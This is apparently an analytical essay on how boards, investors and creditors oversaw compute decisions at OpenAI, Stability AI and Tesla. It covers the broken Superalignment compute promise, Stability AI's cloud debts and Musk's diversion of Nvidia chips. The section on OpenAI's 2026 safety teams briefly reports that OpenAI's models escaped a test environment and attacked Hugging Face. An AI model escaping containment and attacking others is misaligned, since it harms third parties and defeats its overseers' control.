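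| End of year | OpenAI's total | 20% of 2023 compute (0.04 GW) as a share of the total | 5% of 2023 compute (0.01 GW) as a share of the total | What 20% of the current total would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% | 0.04 GW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.12 GW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.38 GW |

By the end of 2025, a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have required 9.5 times as much as a promise of a fixed amount. That figure is based on electrical power, which understates the growth because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed amount that started as 20% of the total would fall to 5% after one year and about 1.3% after two.

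The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be keeping its promise. Even 0.04 GW for all four years is only 0.16 gigawatt-years, or about 31 days of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But a delay would defeat much of the purpose, since researchers were supposed to solve the problem before superintelligence arrived.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI budgeted compute by team and reassessed the budget every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that it received far less than 20% in the regular budget and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

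The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the team's chip shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after that, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts could be true, since losing Sutskever could have worsened an existing shortage.

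These people all spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances against OpenAI. They also had reason to fear for their jobs or their shares, because former employees who criticised the company could lose their equity under its exit agreements at the time. Leike supported the main point under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

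Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, but put more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. Less than ten days after the team ended, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

There is no public evidence that the board voted on the original promise or on disbanding the team. In July 2023 the directors included Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, so half the board probably knew about the promise. Any later breach would have been harder for the directors to notice because no single decision cancelled the 20% commitment. Executives below Altman repeatedly turned down requests for computing power, and each refusal might have looked like routine scheduling.

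The directors could have ordered OpenAI to supply the chips, but they would first have needed to know how many the team was getting. In ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said it had been "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the company's few formal safety processes worked. OpenAI rejected her comments and cited the WilmerHale review. Toner was talking about safety processes in general, but directors who could not get reliable answers about those would probably have struggled to audit a compute budget too.

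People outside the company had even less power. The promise was a sentence in a public announcement, and the team had no contract for the chips. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing power it was giving to safety research.

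Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would still give 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it expected contributions from many teams. But it offered the compute for work on superintelligence specifically, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The promise is much easier to keep if ordinary product safety counts towards the 20%.

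The episode damaged OpenAI's credibility. Kahn asked whether the public should trust the company's other commitments, and the senators cited his article in their letter. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. The compute shortage was only one cause of the damage, as OpenAI was also criticized that month over its exit agreements and over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson.

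### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. About two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best software on several measures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot without specifying exactly which fixes should come first.

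Altman moved staff and attention towards making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions. He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal's report of the memo. Delaying advertising could have cost OpenAI revenue, since most people used ChatGPT without paying and the company had not yet tried to sell advertisements on it (Associated Press, 2025).

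OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. According to Kahn (2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red. That is plausible, since ten days is too short to develop a major model, although extra staff might have sped up the final stages. On the day of the release, Altman said in an interview quoted by The Standard that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. He may have overestimated the threat at first, or wanted to reassure customers and investors.

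Altman, who was a director as well as chief executive, made the decision, so at least one board member knew about it. There is no public evidence that the rest of the board approved the memo or saw it beforehand. The directors had the legal authority to reverse the decision, but they would have had to act quickly. Windows Central quoted Altman as saying that code reds usually lasted six to eight weeks and that this one might end in January. If a board meets every 90 days, a code red of that length could begin and end between two meetings.

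Nothing in the reports suggests that Altman took compute from safety research. He postponed some new products to defend an existing one, a commercial decision of the kind that courts, and usually boards, leave to managers, so the harm to OpenAI's reputation was small. The memo amounted to an admission that Google was catching up, but Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company* that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was able to present it as a way to make the company focus.

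Some effects may have lasted longer than eight weeks. Dataconomy, summarising Financial Times reporting, linked the memo to a wider reorganisation in which OpenAI wound down several projects unrelated to language models and left its image and video generation teams with limited resources. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research and that putting research into products sped up scientific feedback.

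### Safety teams and Brockman's priorities in 2026

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president. The merger could help safety researchers get early access to new models and the chips to test them. It could also let one executive settle disputes between safety and research before Altman or the directors hear about them.

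A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company explained the change as "streamlining" before a stock market listing. Different senior employees in existing teams took over responsibility for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and apparently nobody lost their job.

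OpenAI denied the main claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides describe specialists responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. For safety, it matters more whether anyone combines their findings before a release. Constantin thought that no single team now had the whole picture, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. The company kept the Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. According to a briefing of 1 September, carried alongside The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*,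 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company planned to limit its abilities in that area.

In its statement, OpenAI named the executive now in charge of the work but not the person who had reorganised it, and there is no public sign that the board voted on the change. The directors could presumably order the company to restore a separate team. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, but it is less clear whether that power extends to how OpenAI organises its staff. OpenAI did not publicly say that this work reported to Jain until after articles such as Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) had appeared.

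Meanwhile Brockman was taking over much of the company's management. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Verge, wrote that Altman remained chief executive while Brockman ran day-to-day operations, and that Brockman's responsibilities had grown as Simo, Lightcap and other executives left. In an August call, Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months in the job. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported the call, and its headline also predicted a "showdown over AI safety."

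The new priority was visible by September, when about 300 corporate security leaders were due at OpenAI's headquarters for a summit. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) said Brockman would announce wider access to the company's tools for public bodies and critical infrastructure operators. He had conceded in a blog post that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" and promised stricter safety requirements, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. OpenAI therefore had safety and commercial reasons to spend more on cybersecurity. It has not disclosed how much compute it moved, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

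Brockman's role makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. If Brockman decides which projects get staff and chips, directors who question only Altman will hear about those decisions second-hand. They can ask Brockman to report to them directly or tell Altman to take back some of the authority. It is not publicly known whether they approved the arrangement. Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not unusual and attracted attention only because OpenAI was prominent.

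### How much discretion executives need

There are good reasons to leave most of these decisions to executives. A rival's release can change the value of a project overnight. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen said OpenAI had used code reds before to make employees drop less important tasks and concentrate on one goal. Such orders would lose much of their benefit if each one had to wait for a board meeting.

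Scheduling chips is also technical work. Friar described compute as an "actively managed portfolio" in which OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and serves routine requests on cheaper machines. The company sometimes has more capacity than customers need and sometimes less. Directors who see a summary every few months are poorly placed to decide which team should have a particular cluster next week.

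A fixed share for safety can also be wasteful. At the roughly 1.45 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's H100, 0.04 GW would power about 27,500 chips, or 1,100 for each of Superalignment's 25 or so members. So small a team probably could not have used them all well in 2023. The chips also had other uses. Friar reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, so 20% of the total would correspond to about $4 billion of revenue a year. This is only a rough estimate of the cost, since OpenAI uses many of its chips for research that does not earn money directly.

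These arguments justify the code red much better than they justify the broken promise. The Superalignment team had projects for the chips it requested, and executives refused them while the team was still far below the promised 20%. If they had decided that the target was too high or the research unpromising, they could have announced a lower figure and explained why. Instead, OpenAI kept the public credit for the promise while its executives decided each quarter how much of it to honour.

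A board could prevent this without scheduling chips itself. It could define the commitment as a share of each year's total chip time, have the finance department report the running figure every quarter, and require the company to get its consent before missing the annual target. Executives would still choose the machines and the timing, and could borrow the safety researchers' chips during an emergency. If the target were 5%, a team that lost all its chips during an eight-week code red would need about 5.9% of the company's chip time in the other 44 weeks to reach the target.

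## Stability AI's unpaid computing bills and its chief executive's departure

Stability AI, a London start-up, had committed to more compute than it could pay for, whereas OpenAI's executives had to decide who should get the chips their company could afford. Stability AI's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, held most of the votes, so his directors and investors could not dismiss him. But by late 2023 he needed new money from investors and more time to pay cloud suppliers.

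Mostaque, who had worked at hedge funds, co-founded the company in 2019. It became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Anyone could download and run the model, which attracted many users but brought in little money.

### More compute than the company could pay for

Stability AI was behind on payments to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its main cloud supplier, even before the company was well known. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) cites a former employee who said the company cleared the backlog only after the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round in September 2022. The investors had reviewed the company's compute contract with Amazon before investing, so they should have known how large the bills would be.

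Semafor reported that by April 2023 the company had spent a significant part of that money, because revenue fell far short of the cost of servers and rapid hiring. Mostaque tried and failed to raise another large round, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion. He disputes that formal discussions of a valuation took place.

Forbes later obtained internal documents, including a financial forecast from October 2023, and Data Center Dynamics and The Decoder summarised them. Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, took other figures from people familiar with the company and from a post that Mostaque had deleted. Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* relayed one set of figures for early 2024, and *Instability at Stability AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a different revenue figure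 for that period.

| Period | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Revenue of $1.2 million | Bergen and Metz |
| October 2023 | Spending of about $8 million a month on bills and payroll | Bergen and Metz |
| October 2023 | Unpaid: $1 million to AWS for July, $7 million to AWS for August, $1 million to Google Cloud, $600,000 to CoreWeave, plus AWS bills for September and October | Data Center Dynamics |
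| November 2023 | Expected revenue of $3 million | Bergen and Metz |
| All of 2023, forecast | Compute costs of $99 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| All of 2023, forecast | Revenue of $11 million and total costs of $153 million | The Decoder |
| February 2024 | Revenue of $5.4 million | *Instability at Stability AI* |
| January to March 2024 | Revenue under $5 million and a loss of more than $30 million | Reuters |
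| May 2024 | Close to $100 million owed to cloud providers and others | Reuters |

On these forecasts, Stability AI would spend $9 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2023 and lose nearly $12 million a month. Its costs for the year would exceed the amount raised in its 2022 funding round by half.

Some of the figures conflict. Compute at $99 million a year comes to $8.25 million a month, which is more than the $8 million reported for all bills and payroll. The $8 million may count only what the company was paying, since it was leaving AWS bills unpaid. Revenue of $5.4 million in February 2024 also conflicts with revenue of less than $5 million for the whole quarter, unless the $5.4 million was a forecast or included income the company had not yet earned.

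Although Stability AI could not pay for its compute, it told investors in its October forecast that it would resell compute as a "managed service". It expected this to bring in $139 million in 2024, or 98% of its revenue. It also considered reselling to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz a cluster of chips that it leased through CoreWeave.

### The investors' campaign against Mostaque

Sri Viswanath, a partner at Coatue, joined Stability AI's board after its 2022 funding round. By the end of January 2023 he had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle. Relations worsened in June, when Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed then told the company's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures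 did not match earlier discussions. Like OpenAI's directors, the investors relied on information from a chief executive they had begun to doubt.

Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October 2023 because Intel was investing in Stability AI and Coatue's significant stake in AMD, a rival chipmaker, created a conflict of interest. Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta also gave up his role as a board observer that autumn, reportedly over the company's direction. Intel's investment eased the cash shortage, but it also led to the departure of a director who had wanted Mostaque replaced.

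On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders, calling on Mostaque to resign and the company to negotiate a sale. It blamed his leadership for the departure of several senior managers and for the company's weak finances. It asked for pay details for Mostaque; his wife, Zehra Qureshi, a former director who had run communications; and the two other executives on the board, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge. Coatue also wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments.

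Coatue had no power to enforce any of this. The board now consisted of Mostaque, O'Donoghue, Trowbridge and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor. O'Shaughnessy was the only non-executive, so under Coatue's proposal he alone would have approved the bonuses of the other three.

Mostaque could also have replaced any director who opposed him. He owned at least 75% of the shares, according to UK filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024). Under the UK Companies Act, shareholders can remove a director with a simple majority of votes and change a company's internal rules with 75%. Investors in the 2022 round paid $101 million for about 10 to 15% of the company, judging by the reported valuations.

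Part of Mostaque's holding was in dispute. *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) described a lawsuit in which co-founder Cyrus Hodes alleged that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15% stake. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque and the company disputed the allegations. Even without those shares, Mostaque would have had a comfortable majority.

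The investors could still refuse to put in more money. They might also have negotiated consent rights in 2022, as MPower's lenders did, but no public evidence shows that they had any over compute spending. Their letter leaked within weeks, which made it harder for Mostaque to run the company and probably to find other backers.

Stability AI explored a sale that autumn, although a spokesperson said "we are not trying to sell the company." It approached Jasper, which makes marketing software, and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. Cohere declined to talk. Mostaque also held talks with the founders of Hugging Face, apparently without result.

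Intel had agreed to invest just under $50 million in Stability AI through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, but Data Center Dynamics reported that it had paid only $20 million. Two people told Bergen and Metz that the investment depended partly on Stability AI using Intel's processors. Stability AI denied that its funding was tied to any particular hardware. If the two people were right, Intel had used Stability AI's need for cash to gain some influence over its choice of hardware.

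Meanwhile, senior staff kept leaving. The departures SiliconANGLE (2024) listed included David Ha, the former chief researcher, and Ed Newton-Rex, the vice president of audio, who quit in November 2023 over the company's use of copyrighted data. Core researchers also left, which hurt the company's chances of a sale because a buyer would be paying in large part for their skills.

### Was the resignation forced?

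Mostaque resigned as chief executive and as a director on the weekend of 23 March 2024. Stability AI announced that the board had appointed Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, as interim co-chief executives while it looked for a permanent chief executive.

Mostaque said the decision was his own. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that "the concentration of power in AI is bad for us all" and that he was leaving to fix this "at Stability & elsewhere." Gülen (2024) reported that he also said he had a majority of the votes and full control of the board. He gave Mathews and Garfinkle a more personal reason, saying that being a chief executive was hard and "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business." He said he had been thinking for a month about leaving and that nobody had a way to remove him.

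Forbes reported, according to The Decoder, that Mostaque stepped down only after his backers united against him. The two accounts are compatible. Nobody could legally remove him, and Bloomberg Law's report indicates that he remained the controlling shareholder after he resigned. He could therefore have tried to replace the board that took over from him, though he apparently did not. He chose to resign, but his company could not pay its suppliers, its largest investors wanted him gone, and his alternatives were poor and getting worse.

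Mostaque's stated reason for resigning, that power in AI was too concentrated, is harder to accept as the whole explanation. He may well have believed this, but he had held such power at Stability AI while its unpaid bills mounted in 2023, and the timing of his resignation fits the cash shortage much better. Resigning also did little to spread power within the company while he kept his shares.

### The rescue and its terms for creditors

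Stability AI's bills remained unpaid after Mostaque left, and by May 2024 it owed about as much as it had expected to spend on compute in all of 2023. Palazzolo's *Stability AI, Facing Cash Crunch, Discusses Sale* reported that the company had talked to at least one potential buyer in the preceding weeks. A spokesperson then confirmed that it was in exclusive talks with a group of technology investors, according to Telecomlive's *Stability AI in talks to raise money from investor group*.

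Stability AI (2024) announced the deal on 25 June. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive, and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, became executive chairman. Wong and Laforte returned to their previous jobs, and O'Shaughnessy retired as chairman. Coatue and Lightspeed, which had been unwilling to support Mostaque, both invested again under the new leadership, presumably at a much lower price, and a Coatue partner joined the board. The Information expected the new funding to shrink the stakes of some existing investors.

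The Wall Street Journal reported that the investors had committed $80 million. According to BusinessCloud, cloud providers and other suppliers gave up more than that by agreeing to forgive the $100 million Stability AI owed them and release it from as much as $300 million in future obligations. The new board could not have undone Mostaque's commitments without the suppliers' agreement.

The suppliers had reasons to agree. In a bankruptcy, they would have competed for the assets of a company that had little cash and whose best-known model was already free to download. Giving up the future obligations also cost them less than $300 million, because they could rent the same machines to other customers. It is not public whether they received anything in return, such as shares or a partial payment.

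### Why creditors act late

A cloud supplier can act faster than a customer's board by switching off the customer's machines. According to SiliconANGLE, Forbes reported in July 2023 that AWS had threatened to do this to Stability AI over unpaid bills. Stability AI was still running up AWS bills in October, so AWS evidently had not cut it off for long, if at all.

A supplier had reason to hesitate, because cutting off the servers might have destroyed the business that was supposed to repay it. But the debt grew while it waited. If the September and October AWS bills were each about as large as August's, the overdue cloud bills came to roughly $24 million by the end of October 2023. Seven months later the company owed close to $100 million, although that figure also included debts to other creditors. Investors were slow too, and 14 months passed between Viswanath's call for a new chief executive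 and Mostaque's resignation.

AWS also had less to gain from intervening than Microsoft did at OpenAI. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was ready to hire its staff. There is no sign that AWS wanted to run Stability AI or decide what it built.

Creditors and investors were mainly protecting their money. Coatue's letter was about leadership, pay and a sale, and the suppliers negotiated over debts. None of the reported demands concerned the company's public aim of making AI openly available, or the copyright problem that led Newton-Rex to quit. Parker promised to keep releasing open models, but that was the new leadership's choice, not a condition of the debt relief. AWS would not have objected if a chief executive had cancelled all safety research to pay its bills on time. Neither group would have had much power over a chief executive with plenty of cash and a majority of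 the votes.

### Stability AI in 2025 and 2026

Mostaque gave up his controlling stake in October 2024. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a compilation of UK company filings, shows that a US company, Stability AI, Inc., replaced him as the registered controller on 28 October.

That December, Akkaraju claimed "triple digit growth" and a clean balance sheet with no debt, according to *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* (Hays, 2024). The accounts for 2024 partly support him. Turnover was £43.9 million, or about $56 million, so if the first quarter brought in less than $5 million, the other three must have averaged about $17 million each. Cash rose from £3.3 million to £19.1 million over the year. But liabilities were £65.2 million, nearly three times the company's assets. These may include money owed to its parent company or advance payments for work it had yet to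 deliver, so they do not necessarily contradict his claim about debt. Still, the company was not yet financially secure.

In 2025 Stability AI turned to the entertainment industry, forming partnerships with Universal Music in October and Warner Music in November. Both invested in a $76 million round in August 2026, along with Sony Music and the games publisher Electronic Arts. Stability AI (2026) reported raising a total of $232 million under Akkaraju, more than twice what Mostaque had raised in 2022. The company also added Coatue's co-founder Thomas Laffont to its board.

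Stability AI did not disclose a valuation, so it is unclear whether its 2022 investors have recovered their losses. Dina (2026) observed in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* that the company's aims had narrowed and that copyright cases against it were continuing. The company still publishes some models openly, including a family of music models trained on licensed recordings, but it now describes itself as a maker of tools for creative professionals.

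## Chips sent from Tesla to Elon Musk's other companies

Because Mostaque needed other people's money, Stability AI's suppliers and investors had some influence over him. Elon Musk, the plaintiff in *Musk v. Altman*, was not short of money, and he ran several companies that wanted the same chips. In December 2023 he had 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla, a listed company, sent first to X, the social network he had bought the year before. The public learned of this from press reports six months later.

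### The Nvidia emails

CNBC first reported the diversion on 4 June 2024, using internal emails from the chipmaker Nvidia. Malik (2024), in *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla*, quoted a December memo in which Nvidia staff wrote that Musk was "redirecting 12K of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla to X instead." The H100 was then Nvidia's most advanced AI chip. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June. CNBC reported that the swap delayed Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million in processors by months.

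The memo named only X, but according to Electrek (2024), other emails concerned Musk's efforts to get chips for xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023. Nvidia staff also doubted his public statement that Tesla would spend about $10 billion on AI computing in 2024, noting in one email that it conflicted with Tesla's bookings. On an earnings call on 23 April 2024, Musk told investors that Tesla would increase its H100s from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. Automotive Dive pointed out that he did not mention the diverted shipment, equal to about a third of the H100s Tesla was running.

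Musk replied on X that "Tesla had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that an extension of the company's Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s to train Tesla's self-driving software (Data Center Dynamics, *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla*).

Musk's claim that Tesla had nowhere to put the chips is plausible, since a building that was unfinished in June 2024 could not have housed them the previous December. But Tesla had room elsewhere for 35,000 H100s by April 2024, and Musk did not say how much of that room was free when he made the swap. The delay cost Tesla very little if he was right. If Tesla could have used the chips, and half the replacements came one month late and half six months late, it lost about $61 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour.

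Even if Musk was right, Tesla gave X an earlier place in the queue when chips were scarce. An unrelated company might have paid for that place, but the memo described a straight swap of earlier chips for later ones.

### Two companies competing for the same chips

When a chief executive moves chips between two teams in one company, the same stockholders take both the gain and the loss. But a decision to send the chips to another company can be affected by the chief executive's own stakes in the two companies.

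Suppose a chief executive owns 15% of one company and 50% of another. A batch of chips would add $100 million to the value of the first or $40 million to the value of the second. Sending the chips to the second company wastes $60 million, but his gain rises from $15 million to $20 million. With these stakes, he benefits from sending the chips to the second company whenever they are worth more than 30% as much there as at the first. He may sincerely believe that the second company needs them more, but his financial interest makes him a poor judge of that.

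Musk was also bargaining with Tesla over his stake. The Decoder's *Elon Musk redirects Nvidia chips for Tesla to xAI* reported that he had demanded at least 25% of Tesla's stock. In January 2024 he wrote that unless he had about 25% voting control, he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla, a threat that a stronger xAI made more credible.

The companies' interests partly aligned, because Tesla could profit from xAI's growth. Tesla earned about $430 million from xAI in 2025, mainly by selling it large batteries, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, a supplement to its annual report for that year. But this business also gave Tesla's directors another set of dealings to supervise.

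### What Tesla's directors should have done

A chief executive in Musk's position should tell the board about the proposed swap and his interest in it, then leave Tesla's decision to a committee of directors who have no stake in X or xAI and use their own advisers. The committee could ask for a fee, guaranteed delivery dates or compensation for the delay. It could also ask Tesla's data centre staff whether they had room for the chips. In this case, their answer would probably have settled the main factual dispute within a day.

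Tesla's audit committee must review and approve any transaction above $120,000 in which Tesla takes part and a director, an executive or another related person has a material interest. The committee considers whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as an unrelated party would offer. The diverted chips were worth more than 4,000 times the threshold. The exchange of orders makes it hard to argue that Nvidia merely changed a delivery schedule and that Tesla made no transaction with X.

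It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the swap, or whether the directors knew about it before CNBC reported it. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited CNBC's report in her *Letter to Tesla Board re Musk Conflicts of Interest*, but by letter she could only press the directors to explain themselves.

By April 2026 Tesla's board considered seven of its nine members independent, all except Musk and his brother Kimbal. Several of the seven had invested in companies or funds connected with other directors, but the board judged these investments too small to matter. Ira Ehrenpreis was a director of both Tesla and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). He did not sit on Tesla's audit committee.

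### The stockholder suits over xAI

On 13 June 2024, nine days after the CNBC report, a union pension fund and two individual investors sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. Law360's *Tesla Investors Sue Over Musk's Extracurricular xAI Diversion* described the case as a derivative suit, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Other stockholders had filed two related suits in the weeks before.

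The plaintiffs alleged that Musk directed Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X and that the board did nothing to stop him, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026). They also accused him of selling Tesla stock on inside information. ClubAlfa's *Tesla, Musk and the Delaware Courts* reported that the xAI plaintiffs wanted the court to make him give up his stake in xAI. That would have removed his conflict of interest, whereas damages would only have compensated Tesla for past losses.

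A few hours after the last suit was filed, Tesla's stockholders approved moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas. The move added a bylaw requiring derivative suits to go to Texas courts. In April 2026, after Musk accused the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery of bias, she reassigned the cases to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, who dismissed them on 13 April.

Foley's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026) gives David's reasons. Stockholders have no permanent right to sue in a particular court, and Tesla had announced the Texas bylaw before any of these plaintiffs sued. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled stockholders about the move, but they made no such claim about the bylaw. David also declined to compare Texas law with Delaware law, because the stockholders had chosen Texas.

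The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Two and a half years after the xAI suit began, no court appears to have decided whether Musk wrongly took anything from Tesla.

Shareholders would find it harder to sue in Texas than in Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains that Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits. In May 2025, Tesla began requiring plaintiffs in these suits to hold at least 3% of its stock, while Delaware sets no minimum. Tesla had about 3.75 billion shares in January 2026, so 3% was about 113 million shares, worth tens of billions of dollars. The fund manager BlackRock held enough to sue alone, but most pension funds would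 need many other shareholders to join them.

David held that under the statute on moving a company, Delaware law still applies to events before the move, but cases about them don't have to stay in Delaware's courts. If the plaintiffs could get past the 3% rule, a Texas judge would therefore have to assess the 2023 chip swap under Delaware's fiduciary duties.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware changed its law in March 2025, partly to discourage other companies from leaving. Before then, a court could find that a shareholder with a fairly small stake controlled a company if that person dominated it in practice. The Court of Chancery had made such a finding about Musk, who held about 22% of Tesla when its board approved his 2018 pay package. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package but left the finding of control in place, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ruling Mollifies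 Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) noted.

The new law introduced the one-third minimum for controlling stockholders who lack a majority, so someone with 22% no longer qualifies, even if the directors readily defer to him. The amendments also strengthened the presumption that directors are independent. Controlling stockholders once needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders to be fully protected from review. For most deals other than taking a company private, either approval is now enough. Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026.

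The amendments do not apply to suits already pending on 17 February 2025, so they do not cover the xAI case as originally filed. They might apply to a new complaint filed in Texas about the same events. If they did, dismissal would deprive the plaintiffs of the older, more favourable law as well as the Delaware court.

Even under the amendments, if nobody at Tesla reviewed the chip swap, Musk could not use the protection for approved transactions and would have to defend the swap as fair. He also owed Tesla a duty of loyalty as a director and chief executive, whether or not he controlled it. Texas law applies to dealings since Tesla's move there in June 2024.

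### Tesla's investment and the SpaceX merger

In November 2025 Tesla asked its stockholders whether it should invest in xAI. Occhino (2026) reports in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* that about 1.06 billion shares were voted in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstaining. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support, although it had 54% of the votes cast for or against.

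The vote was not binding, and on 16 January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway. Tesla's policy required the audit committee to approve the investment, but the company's account of the deal omits how the committee voted. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment* reported that Tesla got the same market terms as other investors in the funding round. Those terms are good evidence that the price was fair, but weaker evidence that Tesla should have invested at all, because the other investors' chief executives did not also run xAI.

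Seventeen days later, SpaceX acquired xAI, which had merged with X the year before. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. Musk ran both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as under common control. Mergers normally need approval from both companies' boards, but it is unclear whether any independent directors approved this one. Because Musk controlled both companies, the deal could not realistically have gone ahead without his support.

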